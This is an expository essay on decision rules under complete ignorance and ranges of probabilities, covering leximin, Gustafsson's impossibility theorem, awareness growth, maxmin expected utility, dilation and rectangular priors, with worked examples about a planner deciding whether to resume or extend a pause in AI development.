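A leximin planner chooses as if all states were equally likely, even though it claims to have no probabilities. Suppose a bet pays 9 if the planner wins and 5 otherwise. The planner is indifferent between betting on any two single states, and would rather bet on "easy", which covers two states, than on "hard, holds", which covers one. Under Savage's theory, which derives a person's probabilities from preferences like these, each state would have a probability of 1/4.

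The weights on the states must be equal. If two states had different weights, a planner adding up weighted utilities would not be indifferent between a bad outcome in one and the same bad outcome in the other, but leximin requires indifference. Equal weights come from Maskin's condition that relabelling the states makes no difference. Consistency alone doesn't require them, since a planner who maximises expected utility with unequal probabilities is just as consistent.

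Another of Maskin's theorems shows how close leximin is to ordinary averaging. Maskin keeps the single ranking, admissibility, the relabelling condition and independence of non-discriminating states, but no longer requires that only the order of outcomes counts. Instead, small changes in the outcomes must not change the choice abruptly, and the choice must not depend on the unit or zero point of the utility scale. The only rule that meets these conditions is the "principle of insufficient reason", which treats all states as equally likely and picks the option with the highest average utility. Both rules count every state equally but differ in how much a bad outcome in one state can outweigh good outcomes in others.

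In the pause example, the equal weights matter less than the steep utilities. Raising the outcome in one state from 0 to 1 adds 625 times as much utility as raising it from 8 to 9. With the same utilities but different probabilities, the planner still prefers the conditional plan to building now unless each "easy" state is more than about 107 times as likely as "hard, holds".

The weights matter more when the planner can't avoid catastrophe but can choose the states in which it happens. Suppose one safeguard would avert catastrophe in two far-fetched states, another would avert it in a single state that everyone takes seriously, and the planner can adopt only one. Leximin selects the first because it leaves fewer states with a catastrophe. A defender of leximin can reply that a planner who objects to this evidently has some idea of which states are more likely, and so isn't completely ignorant.

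But it is also doubtful whether leximin fits complete ignorance. Giang requires a completely ignorant planner to regard every event as equally plausible, unless it is certain or impossible, and points out that no single probability function can represent this. Equal weights give "easy" a probability of 1/2 and "easy, holds" a probability of 1/4, so they don't meet this requirement. Maskin thinks the condition that best captures complete ignorance is that dividing a state into several should never affect the choice, and leximin doesn't meet that condition. The planner's consistency therefore depends on a way of counting states that is hard to justify by ignorance alone and that gives different weights if someone redraws the list.

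### Possibilities of different grades

Planners often consider some possibilities more remote than others but cannot give probabilities. Ben Amor and colleagues study this case. In their decision trees, each branch after a chance event has a grade of possibility between 0 (impossible) and 1 (entirely possible), and at least one branch after each event has grade 1.

The ordinary rules for such trees come in two versions. The pessimistic version scores each path through the tree by the larger of its outcome and 1 minus its possibility, so a bad outcome counts for less if it is remote. A plan's score is its lowest path score. The optimistic version scores each path by the smaller of its outcome and its possibility, and a plan's score is its highest path score. Both versions suffer from the drowning effect, so Ben Amor and colleagues replace the single scores with lexicographic comparisons. If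 every branch has grade 1, the pessimistic comparison becomes leximin, with each path counting as one state.

Whether the refined rules are consistent depends on when the planner simplifies the tree. Planners usually merge the stages first. They give each path the lowest possibility grade along it, then compare plans using only the outcomes and these combined grades. Ben Amor and colleagues give a counterexample that uses the optimistic version. A person running a start-up reaches a second decision, whether to invest or advertise, with possibility 0.4. With possibility 1, the company goes down another branch, where the outcome is always 0.8.

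| At the second decision | Possibility of outcome 0.9 | Possibility of outcome 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 1 | 1 |
| Advertise | 0.5 | 1 |

At the second decision, investing is better than advertising because the good outcome is more possible and the bad outcome is equally possible. But if the planner merges the stages at the start, the good outcome (0.9) has possibility 0.4 under both plans, since 0.4 is lower than both 1 and 0.5. The bad outcome (0.1) also has possibility 0.4 under both. The two plans now look identical, so a planner could choose the one that includes advertising and then drop it at the second decision. A lexicographic comparison cannot prevent this, because merging has removed the difference.

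The remedy is to keep every grade along every path. The path to 0.9 then has the grades 0.4, 1 and 0.9 if the planner invests, and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 if the planner advertises. Sorted from lowest to highest, the lists are (0.4, 0.9, 1) and (0.4, 0.5, 0.9). The first list is better at the second position, and all other paths are the same, so the plan to invest ranks higher from the start. Ben Amor and colleagues prove that comparing whole plans this way always satisfies "strict monotonicity", which means that adding the same branch to two plans never changes how they rank. The shared branch cancels out, which is also what keeps a leximin planner consistent.

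Their algorithm is a form of backward induction that carries back a table of paths instead of a single number. At each chance event, it combines the tables from the branches, adds the grade of each branch to its paths, and sorts the result. At each decision, it compares the tables line by line and keeps the best one. The amount of computation grows only polynomially with the size of the tree.

Ben Amor and colleagues also prove that these lexicographic rules are equivalent to expected utility with probabilities and utilities that shrink by many orders of magnitude from one grade to the next. In the start-up example, the grade 0.9 becomes 0.2, the grade 0.4 becomes 10⁻³⁰ and the grade 0.1 becomes 10⁻⁹¹, before the probabilities at each chance event are scaled to add up to 1. The weights are now unequal because the planner has put information about the possibilities into the tree.

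The experiments used 100 random trees of each of six sizes, with between 5 and 5,461 decision points. The lexicographic algorithm took less than a second even on the largest trees. At most 82% of the plans that were best under the ordinary rules were also best under the lexicographic ones, and the share fell as the trees gained stages. So drowning was common in these trees, though the figures may not carry over to real decisions. The expected-utility version was 1.5 to 2 times as fast, but fewer than 80% of its plans were best under the lexicographic rules, because it uses numbers too small for a computer to store exactly. A planner with a tree as small as the pause example can avoid both drowning and rounding errors by comparing the full lists of outcomes directly.

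## How can redrawing the list of possibilities overturn a leximin plan?

A planner who uses leximin is guaranteed to stick to the original plan only if they count the same states, with the same outcomes, at every stage. They can violate this condition by counting each outcome once however many states lead to it, by splitting a state in two partway through, or by discovering a possibility that wasn't on the original list.

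### Counting each outcome once

Some economists leave states out and describe an option only by the set of outcomes it might have. The usual reasons, which Arlegi gives in *Rational Evaluation of Actions Under Complete Uncertainty*, are that there may be too many states to keep track of and that the way people divide the possibilities into states is largely arbitrary. Alcalde-Unzu, Arlegi and Ballester (2012), in *Uncertainty with ordinal likelihood information*, add that it is sometimes impossible to match outcomes to states.

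Set-based leximin compares the worst outcomes in two sets, then the second-worst distinct outcomes, and so on. If one set runs out and all the outcomes compared so far are equal, the larger set ranks higher under Arlegi's definition. In a made-up example, a planner will receive a report during a pause and must decide what to do if it is favourable. If the report is unfavourable, the outcome is 1 whatever the planner does.

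| | Favourable, state 1 | Favourable, state 2 | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume if favourable | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Extend if favourable | 2 | 2 | 1 |

At the start, the plan to resume has the outcomes {1, 3} and the plan to extend has {1, 2}. The worst outcomes are equal and 3 is better than 2, so the planner intends to resume. After the favourable report arrives, resuming still has the outcomes {1, 3}, but extending has only {2}. The worst outcome is now 1 for resuming and 2 for extending, so the planner extends, although nothing unforeseen has happened.

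The reversal occurs because the plan to resume leads to 1 in two states, but the set contains that 1 only once. Counting every state gives 1, 1, 3 for resuming and 1, 2, 2 for extending. The planner then prefers extending from the start, because the second-worst outcome of extending is 2 rather than 1, and still prefers it after the report.

Set-based leximin does badly in the main pause example too. Building now has the outcomes {0, 9}, and its second-worst outcome is better than any other plan's, so the planner builds. Among the plans that include a pause, "resume if easy, abandon if hard" has {0, 6, 8} and "resume if easy, extend if hard" has {0, 5, 6, 8}. Extending replaces one of two catastrophes with a 5, but the set still contains a 0. The rule therefore compares the second-worst outcomes, 6 and 5, and prefers abandoning. After a "hard" report, the planner compares {0, 5} with {0}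 and extends after all.

In *Sequentially consistent rules of choice under complete uncertainty*, Arlegi (2007) describes people who judge a set by one outcome that stands out, and look at another only if there is a tie. "Sequentially consistent" here means that the outcome that stands out should still do so when other outcomes are removed, which is different from keeping to a plan. In the earlier paper, Arlegi gives the example of Gage, who looks at the best outcome if a set has an odd number of members and at the worst if it has an even number. If the worst of three outcomes is removed, Gage switches from the best outcome to the middle one.

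Set-based leximin passes this test, since removing better outcomes from a set doesn't change its worst outcome. But the test doesn't cover the reversal above, where the favourable report removes the worst outcome of extending, the 1. Giang uses "sequential consistency" for a different condition, the folding-back condition that rules out Hurwicz.

### Dividing a state partway through

Counting every state prevents that reversal but allows another. Suppose the planner lists three states. In x, resuming leads to catastrophe because alignment fails. In y, extending the pause leads to catastrophe because a rival breaks it. In z, neither catastrophe happens.

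| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Extend | 5 | 0 | 4 |

The sorted outcomes are 0, 6, 9 for resuming and 0, 4, 5 for extending, so the planner intends to resume. Before the planner acts, researchers divide x into two ways alignment could fail. In x₁ the developers specify the wrong goal, and in x₂ they specify the right goal but the system learns a different one. Each option has the same outcome in x₁ as in x₂. The sorted outcomes are now 0, 0, 6, 9 for resuming and 0, 4, 5, 5 for extending, so the planner extends, even though the researchers have learned nothing about which state is actual.

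More generally, if researchers divide x into m states and y into k states, the planner resumes only if m is no larger than k. Researchers can therefore push the planner towards extending the pause by dividing alignment failures more finely, or towards resuming by dividing the ways of cheating on a pause more finely, without any evidence that those failures are likely.

A planner who assigned probabilities to the states would not have this problem, because dividing x would also divide its probability between x₁ and x₂. But Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, shows that the problem also affects the principle of insufficient reason, which gives every state the same probability. For example, an option worth 8 in one state and 2 in another averages 5 and beats an option worth 1 and 7, which averages 4. Dividing the second state in two changes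 the averages to 4 and 5, so the ranking reverses.

Some leximin rankings stay the same under any such division. In the main pause example, the conditional plan leads to catastrophe only in "hard, broken". Building now leads to catastrophe both there and in "hard, holds", so it has more catastrophic states however finely the list is divided. To test any pair of plans, we can find the lowest level of outcome that the two plans reach in different sets of states. If one plan reaches that level in every state where the other does, and in others too, it ranks lower under every division. If each plan reaches it in a state where the other does not, as with x and y, enough dividing can reverse the ranking. By this test, the conditional plan ranks above all four of its rivals under every division.

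### Gustafsson's impossibility theorem

It would be convenient to have a rule that ignores duplicate states without the faults of set-based leximin. Gustafsson proves that no rule can meet all of the following conditions:

- **Transitivity:** if a is at least as good as b, and b is at least as good as c, then a is at least as good as c.
- **Expansion consistency:** adding another option doesn't change how two options rank.
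- **Pairwise state symmetry:** two options are equally good if they are the only ones available and swapping the outcomes of two states turns one into the other, provided neither state is more probable.
- **State-individuation invariance:** dividing a state into two duplicates doesn't change how options rank.
- **Strong statewise dominance:** an option is better than another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one.

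The proof begins with two states, S and T. Option A gives 2 in S and 1 in T, and option B gives 1 in S and 2 in T, so the two options are equally good by symmetry. We then divide T into T₁ and T₂ and add an option C.

| | S | T₁ | T₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A and B are still equally good after the division by invariance, and they remain so when C is added by expansion consistency. Swapping the outcomes in S and T₂ turns B into C, so B and C would be equally good if they were the only options, and by expansion consistency they are equally good when A is available too. A and C are then equally good by transitivity. But C is at least as good as A in every state and better in T₁, so dominance requires C to be better, and the five conditions therefore cannot all hold.

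Gustafsson notes that leximin violates invariance, while maximin and the Hurwicz rule violate strong dominance. Set-based leximin also violates dominance, since A, B and C all have the outcomes {1, 2} and so tie.

The theorem depends on the strong form of dominance. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), Gustafsson took the axioms from the economist Ken Binmore, who took them from the mathematician John Milnor. Binmore's list requires only that an option rank higher overall if it is better in every state, and maximin meets all its conditions. Gustafsson requires more because an option like C has an advantage over A and no disadvantage.

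Schwarz notes in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance* that philosophers have contested several of the conditions. Some argue that a risk-averse person may violate strong dominance and a polite person may violate expansion consistency. Schwarz replies that the theorem applies whatever the chooser values. Someone who cares only about their own immediate pleasure cannot appeal to risk aversion or politeness, and still cannot meet all five conditions.

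Staged decisions give a further reason to keep dominance. Suppose plans A and C differ only in what the planner does after a report that T₁ is actual. After that report, the planner will prefer 2 to 1 and so prefer C. But a planner who accepts the other four conditions ranks A and C equally at the start, so they may choose A and will then abandon it after the report. Ignoring duplicate states therefore brings back the drift that affects maximin, under any rule that keeps transitivity, expansion consistency and symmetry. If the planner counts duplicates instead, the plan is stable only while the list of possibilities stays the same.

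### Which states count as different?

This dependence on the list would be less of a problem if there were one correct list. Gustafsson suggests treating two states as different if and only if some possible option has different outcomes in them. Two outcomes count as the same if rationality requires the chooser to be indifferent between them.

In the example with x, y and z, resuming and extending each have the same outcome in x₁ as in x₂. But we can imagine a safeguard that corrects badly specified goals but not goals the system learns by accident. It would avert catastrophe in x₁ but not in x₂, so under the principle they are two states, and they were two states even before the researchers drew the distinction. If this were the only distinction to draw, the planner should have counted four states at the start and planned to extend, and the plan would not have been reversed.

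But we can draw many more distinctions. Developers can specify a wrong goal in countless ways, and for any two of them we can imagine a safeguard that works against only one. The same goes for the ways a rival could break the pause. Gustafsson concedes that the principle would probably "explode the number of states". The choice between resuming and extending would then depend on whether x or y has more parts, which nobody could work out. Schwarz suspects that the numbers are infinite and is unsure whether the principle is coherent when combined with equal probabilities.

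Considering only the available options would shorten the list of possibilities, since x₁ and x₂ would count as one state until someone builds the safeguard. Gustafsson rejects this because adding an option could then change how the existing ones rank. Shortening the list this way would also cause reversals of its own. Suppose that building at once, an option the planner rejected, would have given 0 in x₁ and 3 in x₂. While that option was open, the planner counted two states and planned to pause and extend. Once the pause begins, that option is gone, so the two states merge and the planner resumes instead of extending.

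Schwarz also objects that counting possibilities can override evidence. Someone who has seen 1,000 ravens, all black, can bet that the next one will be black or that it won't. There are more ways for a raven to be some other colour, so a planner who gives each way equal weight would bet against black. In the case of a pause, a long run of successful alignment tests would not change the count unless it ruled out some failures completely.

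Schwarz prefers a proposal based on work by the philosopher Roger White, in which states get equal weight only if the evidence is neutral between them. That would stop researchers from changing the decision just by describing one kind of failure in more detail. But as Schwarz says, the proposal amounts to telling the planner to adopt degrees of belief, and a planner who has them is no longer completely ignorant.

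### A possibility nobody had listed

Even a planner with a good principle for dividing states can apply it only to possibilities someone has thought of. Suppose the report in the main pause example reads "easy", so the planner is about to resume, since resuming gives outcomes of 8 and 6 while extending gives 5 and 1. Someone then points out that a small group could use the resumed technology to seize power. In this new state, resuming gives 0 and extending gives 3. The sorted outcomes are now 0, 6, 8 for resuming and 1, 3, 5 for extending, so the planner extends.

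In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson call this kind of change awareness growth and distinguish two forms of it. Their example is a tenant who is deciding whether to buy a flat and has considered only whether the rent will go up. If the tenant realises that the landlord might sell, the list of possibilities expands. If the tenant realises that interest rates might rise, each possibility in which the tenant buys divides in two, which Steele and Stefánsson call refinement. The power grab is an expansion. The division of x is an unusual refinement because it affects neither resuming nor extending, whereas interest rates affect how well buying turns out.

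Many economists and philosophers who study awareness growth accept a rule called Reverse Bayesianism, which limits how far such growth may change someone's mind. If one possibility seemed twice as likely as another before the list grew, it should still seem twice as likely afterwards. Steele and Stefánsson argue that this rule has counterexamples and that no general rule governs how beliefs should change when awareness grows. On their view, a planner who drops a plan because of an unforeseen danger need not have made a mistake. The same follows from Hill's test of consistency, since the planner had not envisaged the danger.

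Dividing x is harder to justify. Steele and Stefánsson accept that relative probabilities stay the same in the special case where the new possibility is not evidence about the old ones. In this example, learning that alignment could fail in two ways rather than one is no evidence about whether x or y is actual. Yet because leximin weights all states equally, dividing x doubles its weight relative to y, and the planner changes course without having learned anything relevant to the choice.

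It also matters whether the planner could have predicted the change of plan. Steele and Stefánsson propose that people who expect their awareness to grow should not predict that they will later rank two options differently, if greater awareness is the only thing that will change by then. People who violate this principle would be willing to pay to stop their better-informed selves from changing course. Paying to bind oneself can be reasonable in other cases. Steele and Stefánsson give the example of a parent of toddlers who has a vasectomy because he expects to forget how hard the sleepless nights were. But his reason does not apply to the planner, whose later self would know more.

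So a government that begins a pause and asks researchers to look for new dangers in resuming should consider what it expects them to find. If it is confident that they will find a danger and that it will then refuse to resume, it shouldn't be planning to resume now. The original plan would be a mistake, and dropping it later would correct that mistake.

A planner can try to prepare for this by adding a column for whatever the list has missed, which Steele and Stefánsson call a subjective catch-all. In their example, a policymaker considers a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. She might favour it in every case she can describe and still reject it because of what she may have overlooked. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, suggest valuing the unknown by asking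 how someone with her beliefs and preferences but greater awareness would judge it. If she thinks she is equally likely to end up valuing the unknown outcome at 2 or at 6, she should value it at 4 now.

That calculation uses probabilities and the sizes of the gaps between outcomes, and a leximin planner has neither. The planner can still add the column but must guess its entries, and the guess can determine the choice. Suppose the report reads "easy" and nobody has yet thought of the power grab. If the planner enters 0 for resuming and anything above 0 for extending, leximin requires extending the pause, however good the listed outcomes of resuming are. If the planner enters 0 for both, the column has no effect and leximin requires resuming.

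## What happens when the planner works with ranges of probabilities?

Complete ignorance is an extreme assumption, since someone running a pause will often know something about the probabilities, for instance that a danger is unlikely but not how unlikely. Economists represent such partial knowledge by a set of probability assignments, and a cautious planner can judge each option by the least favourable assignment in the set. A planner who follows this rule can end up reversing a plan outright, which cannot happen under maximin over states. Breaking ties as leximin does doesn't prevent the reversal.

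### Maxmin expected utility

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out axioms for this rule, maxmin expected utility, in 1989. If C is the set of probability assignments, the value of an option f is

V(f) = the minimum, over all P in C, of Σ P(s) × u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over the states s and u measures how good an outcome is. The planner picks the option with the highest V. If C contains only one assignment, this is ordinary expected utility. Expected values depend on the size of the gaps between outcomes, so the numbers in this section show more than order.

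When evidence arrives, the usual method is prior-by-prior updating. The planner applies Bayes' rule separately to each assignment in the set, dividing the probability of each remaining state by the total probability of all remaining states. The updated assignments form the new set, and the planner again looks for the lowest expected value.

Faro and Lefort (2019), in *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality*, give this method an axiomatic foundation. Their planner has two rankings. The first places one option above another only if it is better under every assignment in the set, so it leaves many pairs unranked. The second ranks every pair and is used when the planner has to choose. Faro and Lefort require choices made after the evidence arrives to be consistent with the first ranking as it stood beforehand. They also require the planner to take a sure outcome unless the uncertain alternative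 is better under every assignment. Together with some standard axioms, these requirements lead to maxmin expected utility with prior-by-prior updating.

### Two training recipes

Suppose a lab tossed a coin to choose which of two training recipes, A or B, to use, and has now paused development. Only one of the recipes produces a safe system, and researchers know only that the probability p that it is A lies between 0.1 and 0.9. Resuming is worth 10 if the lab used the safe recipe and 0 if it used the other. Extending the pause is worth 4 either way.

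| | Used A, A is safe | Used A, B is safe | Used B, A is safe | Used B, B is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | p/2 | (1 − p)/2 | p/2 | (1 − p)/2 |
| Resume | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Extend | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Before anyone learns which recipe the lab used, the probability that resuming is safe is p/2 + (1 − p)/2, which is 1/2 whatever p is. Resuming is therefore worth 5 under every assignment, so the planner intends to resume.

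If the lab discloses that it used A, the probability that resuming is safe becomes p, which may be as low as 0.1. The lowest expected value of resuming is then 1, so the planner extends the pause for a guaranteed 4. If the lab discloses that it used B, the probability of safety is 1 − p, which may also be as low as 0.1, and the planner again extends the pause. The planner knows from the start that it will abandon the plan in either case.

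This is dilation, in which a range of probabilities widens whatever the answer to an inquiry. Here a single value, 1/2, widens to a range from 0.1 to 0.9. The coin toss had kept the probability at 1/2 whatever the value of p, because any value that counts against one recipe counts equally in favour of the other. Once the planner learns the recipe, the probability depends on p, even though learning the recipe gives no evidence about which one is safe.

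Applying leximin to the expected values gives the same rankings as comparing only the lowest ones when those are not tied, as in the following example. The planner considers nine probability assignments, with p equal to 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. Before the disclosure, resuming has an expected value of 5 under every assignment and extending has 4, so leximin ranks resuming higher. After the disclosure, resuming has the values 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9, while extending still has 4 under every assignment. Leximin then ranks extending higher, because it compares the lowest values first and 1 is less than 4.

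The proof that leximin is dynamically consistent does not apply here because the planner is comparing expected values under probability assignments rather than outcomes in states. The disclosure rules out none of the nine assignments, but it changes the expected value of resuming under eight of them. The planner would be consistent if it applied leximin to the four states. It would compare 0, 0, 10, 10 for resuming with 4, 4, 4, 4 for extending the pause before the disclosure, and 0, 10 with 4, 4 after it, and would extend the pause both times. But this method ignores the planner's knowledge that resuming has an even chance of being safe.

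### Paying not to know

A planner who foresees the reversal has a reason to keep the recipe secret. If the lab says nothing, the planner resumes, which is worth 5. If the lab discloses the recipe, the planner extends, which is worth 4. The planner would therefore accept any loss smaller than 1 to prevent the disclosure.

*Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) gives a simple argument that nobody should pay to avoid hearing the answer. Information received before a decision enlarges the set of available strategies, because the planner remains free to ignore it. In the example, the planner could hear the answer and resume anyway, which gives the same outcome in every state as resuming without the answer and saves the payment. Paying not to hear the answer is therefore worse in every state than an available alternative. The difficulty is that the planner will no longer want to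 resume after hearing the answer.

This would be an awkward property in a regulator overseeing a pause. A regulator would want to ask labs early on how they trained their systems, but in this example a cautious one would pay them not to answer.

Some theorists blame the method of updating. Critics of prior-by-prior updating object that it can make all news bad news, as in the example, where the planner's prospects fall from 5 to 4 whichever answer arrives. Gul and Pesendorfer (2018) propose another rule, under which planners evaluate prospects by backward induction and consider only what can still happen. These planners' preferences do not change over time, but they may care about when information arrives.

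### Rectangular sets

Another response keeps the updating method but changes the set of priors. Epstein and Schneider (2003) prove in *Recursive multiple-priors* that planners who use maxmin expected utility throughout are dynamically consistent if and only if they update prior by prior and their set of priors is rectangular.

A rectangular set contains every combination of its probabilities for the evidence with its probabilities given each piece of evidence. For a report with two possible readings, E and F, we take any three assignments P₀, P₁ and P₂ from the set. We use P₀ for the probabilities of the two readings, P₁ for what follows if the report reads E, and P₂ for what follows if it reads F:

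Q(s) = P₀(E) × P₁(s given E) + P₀(F) × P₂(s given F).

The set is rectangular if every such Q already belongs to it.

The set in the recipe example is not rectangular. A and B each have a probability of 1/2, and the probability of safety is p given A and 1 − p given B, so if one is 0.1, the other must be 0.9. On a graph with the two probabilities of safety as its axes, the set is a diagonal line. The smallest rectangular set that contains it is the whole square, in which each probability can take any value from 0.1 to 0.9 independently of the other.

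The square includes an assignment under which resuming has only a 0.1 chance of being safe, whichever recipe the lab used, so resuming is worth 1 from the start. The table compares the four plans under the two sets.

| Plan | Lowest value, original set | Lowest value, rectangular set |
|---|---|---|
| Resume either way | 5 | 1 |
| Extend either way | 4 | 4 |
| Resume if A, extend if B | 2.5 | 2.5 |
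| Extend if A, resume if B | 2.5 | 2.5 |

With the rectangular set, the planner intends from the start to extend and still wants to after either answer. The planner also has no reason to pay to prevent the disclosure, since the planner would extend without it too.

This works because a planner with a rectangular set can find a plan's lowest value one branch at a time. The least favourable assignment after "A" no longer restricts the least favourable one after "B". The plan's value is the lowest weighted average of the branch values under any weights the set allows for the two answers. Improving a branch cannot lower that average, so the best choice on each branch is part of a best plan. With the original set, the planner could not combine the worst case for "A" with the worst case for "B", so the whole plan looked better than either of its parts.

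The set of all possible probability assignments is also rectangular, because it contains every combination. An option's lowest expected value under this set is the value of its worst outcome, since one assignment gives the worst state a probability of 1. Maxmin expected utility therefore becomes maximin, which is why maximin avoids this kind of reversal. Maximin still produces ties, because some assignments give a report no chance of reading "easy" and so give no weight to what the planner does after that reading. If every assignment in a rectangular set gives each reading some minimum positive probability, improving any branch improves the plan.

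The recipe example shows a drawback of rectangularity: the planner becomes consistent by taking seriously a possibility that the description of the case rules out. The planner knows that the lab chose the recipe by tossing a coin, so the choice had nothing to do with which recipe is safe. But under the assignments added to fill the square, the lab's choice does depend on which recipe is safe. Under the one that makes resuming worth only 1, the lab strongly tends to pick the dangerous recipe.

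### A panel of experts

The same problem arises for a government that consults experts. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2022), in *Dynamically consistent objective and subjective rationality*, represent each expert by one probability assignment. If all the experts rank one policy above another, the government follows them. If they disagree, it applies a precautionary principle and judges each policy by the expert most pessimistic about it. This is maxmin expected utility over the set of the experts' probability assignments.

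Their main example concerns climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The experts agree that the probability of low sensitivity is 1/3, but their probabilities for medium sensitivity range from 1/6 to 1/2. One policy pays 10 if sensitivity is low or high, and another pays 10 if it is medium or high. At first, the lowest expected payoffs are 5 for the first policy and about 6.7 for the second, so the government prefers the second. If it then learns that sensitivity is not high, the lowest expected payoffs become 4 and about 3.3, and it prefers the first. If it learns that sensitivity is high, both policies pay 10. The government therefore starts out preferring the second policy even though it will not prefer it after either finding.

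Bastianello and colleagues recommend adding imaginary experts until the panel is rectangular. Each new expert must agree with some original expert about how likely each report is, and with some original expert, possibly a different one, about what follows from it. The rectangular set is the largest that meets both conditions. With this set, the government values the first policy at 5 and the second at about 4.4, so it chooses the first from the start. Another of their examples shows that adding only some of the permitted experts may not be enough.

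Their second application is a decision about whether to lock down a country against a new virus, which may be deadly, a false alarm or an ordinary flu. A lockdown makes the government popular only if the virus is deadly, and staying open makes the government popular only if the virus is not deadly. All the experts put the probability of a deadly virus at 1/3, but their probabilities for a false alarm range from 1/90 to 59/90. They therefore agree that staying open is better, because it has a 2/3 probability of making the government popular, compared with 1/3 for a lockdown.

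The government also expects to learn whether the virus is flu. If it isn't flu, the experts' probabilities that it is deadly range from about 0.34 to 0.97, and the precautionary rule favours a lockdown. Once Bastianello and colleagues make the panel rectangular by adding experts, the government prefers a lockdown from the start, against the unanimous advice of the original experts. One of the added experts puts the probability that the virus is deadly at about 0.96, although every original expert put it at 1/3.

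Part of this result comes from offering only two policies. A government that can wait for the report could also plan to stay open if the virus is flu and lock down otherwise. This plan is best under the rectangular set, because its lowest probability of being popular is about 0.34, compared with 0.12 for locking down at once and 0.04 for staying open throughout.

That solution is not available in the recipe example, because every assignment in the original set ranks resuming above extending, 5 to 4, and the rectangular set reverses that ranking. Bastianello and colleagues note that admitting every possible probability assignment would also make choices consistent, but would ignore the experts completely. A rectangular set keeps more of what the experts said, but it can still discard the one comparison on which they all agreed.

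Faro and Lefort see less need for a repair, because they think a planner who falls back on the worst case only because a choice is unavoidable need not be dynamically consistent. Comparisons that come out the same under every assignment are consistent without any change to the set. In the recipe example, resuming is better under every assignment before the disclosure. Afterwards, resuming is worth anything from 1 to 9, so the comparison depends on the assignment. This leads to a reversal only when the planner uses the worst case to decide.

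### Which reports did the planner expect?

Hill argues that the conflict between consistency and ranges of probabilities comes from judging planners by contingencies they never had in mind. To see how far this helps, suppose the planner in the recipe example thinks the lab may either disclose the recipe or say nothing. The planner would resume if the lab said nothing, but would extend the pause if it disclosed the recipe, whichever answer it gave. Because these later preferences differ, the earlier ranking doesn't have to match any single one of them.

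Hill shows how to build a consistent initial set in such cases. The planner picks one probability assignment from the set expected after each message and averages them, weighted by the probabilities of the messages. Doing this for every possible combination of picks gives the initial set. If silence has probability r and the two answers are equally likely, resuming regardless is then worth 5r + (1 − r), or 1 + 4r, which exceeds 4 when r is above 3/4. So a planner who thinks the lab will probably keep its secret can rank resuming above extending at the start, extend after a disclosure, and still be consistent in Hill's sense.

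But in the original example, the planner knows that the lab will disclose the recipe. Hill proves that if a consistent planner expects to learn exactly one of a list of mutually exclusive answers, the planner's set of probabilities must be rectangular with respect to those answers. The set in the example isn't rectangular, so either the planner doesn't expect exactly these two answers, which contradicts the example, or the planner is inconsistent by Hill's test. Hill's reply therefore works for many planners whom a theorist would wrongly call inconsistent, but not for this one.

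Hill also explains why planners might refuse information. Planners who agree to receive a report know what they are going to learn about, so their beliefs may change before it arrives. It is then a mistake to compare accepting and refusing using one fixed set of probabilities. Hill proves that a consistent planner never loses by accepting information, whatever the options, if and only if the set of probabilities held after accepting lies inside the set held after refusing. On this account, planners turn down free information only when accepting it would mean losing other information they expected to receive. For instance, an investor who expects to hear whether a drug's performance is regular might not ask whether it is bad, believing that they would then hear only the answer to that question.

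The recipe example fits this account badly. The planner has the diagonal line after refusing, but a consistent planner needs a rectangular set after accepting, and the only rectangular sets inside the diagonal are single points. The planner could therefore be sure that the disclosure would never leave it worse off only by settling on one exact value of p, which means giving up the range. If the planner adopts the square instead, accepting is worth 4 and refusing is worth 5, a difference Hill would call the opportunity cost of accepting. The only knowledge lost is that the coin toss was independent of which recipe is safe, and it is hard to see why hearing the result should make anyone forget that.

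### Searching too long and stopping too soon

During a pause, researchers usually keep looking for evidence, and someone must decide when to stop looking. *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping* (Auster, Che and Mierendorff, 2022) studies a planner who uses maxmin expected utility with prior-by-prior updating and foresees the resulting changes of mind.

In one of their examples, the head of a biotech company is looking for proof that a drug works. If the drug works, proof arrives at random, at a constant average rate; otherwise it never arrives. Searching has a constant running cost, and at any time the company can stop and irreversibly either launch the drug or drop it. The longer the search goes on without success, the less likely it is that the drug works.

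This example uses made-up numbers to illustrate the problem. The right decision is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. The unit of time is the average wait for proof if the drug works, and each unit of time spent searching subtracts 0.1 from the payoff. A planner with a single probability that the drug works would then give up when that probability fell to 0.1. Our planner starts with a range from 0.5 to 0.8.

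At the start, the main worry is that the search will be futile, so the worst case is the lowest probability that the drug works. The planner intends to drop the drug when that probability reaches 0.1, after about 2.2 units of time. By then the highest probability has fallen only to about 0.31. When the planner is about to drop the drug, the main worry becomes that it works after all, so the highest probability is now the worst case. At 0.31 the search is still worthwhile, so the planner continues until the highest probability has also fallen to 0.1, after about 3.6 units.

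A planner who foresees this delay may try to prevent it by stopping early. Auster and colleagues find that the planner stops at random, at a rate that makes the expected payoff the same whether or not the drug works. If the planner were certain to stop, the worst case would be that the drug works, which is a reason to continue. But the worst case under a plan to continue for certain is that the drug doesn't work and the search drags on.

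With the numbers above, their equations imply that this random stopping occurs while the highest probability falls from about 0.53 to 0.48 and the lowest from about 0.22 to 0.19. The planner has roughly a 5% chance of dropping the drug during that period, although every probability in the range is still well above 0.1. A planner with any single probability in the range would have kept searching. If the planner does not stop in this period, the long search follows. Auster and colleagues show that widening the initial range makes both problems worse.

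A pause has the same structure if researchers are looking for proof that a system is safe and the choice is between deploying it and giving it up for good. The planner might give up while the search is still promising, or keep searching long after the original plan said to stop. In the model, both final decisions are irreversible, but a government that gives up on a system could usually reconsider.

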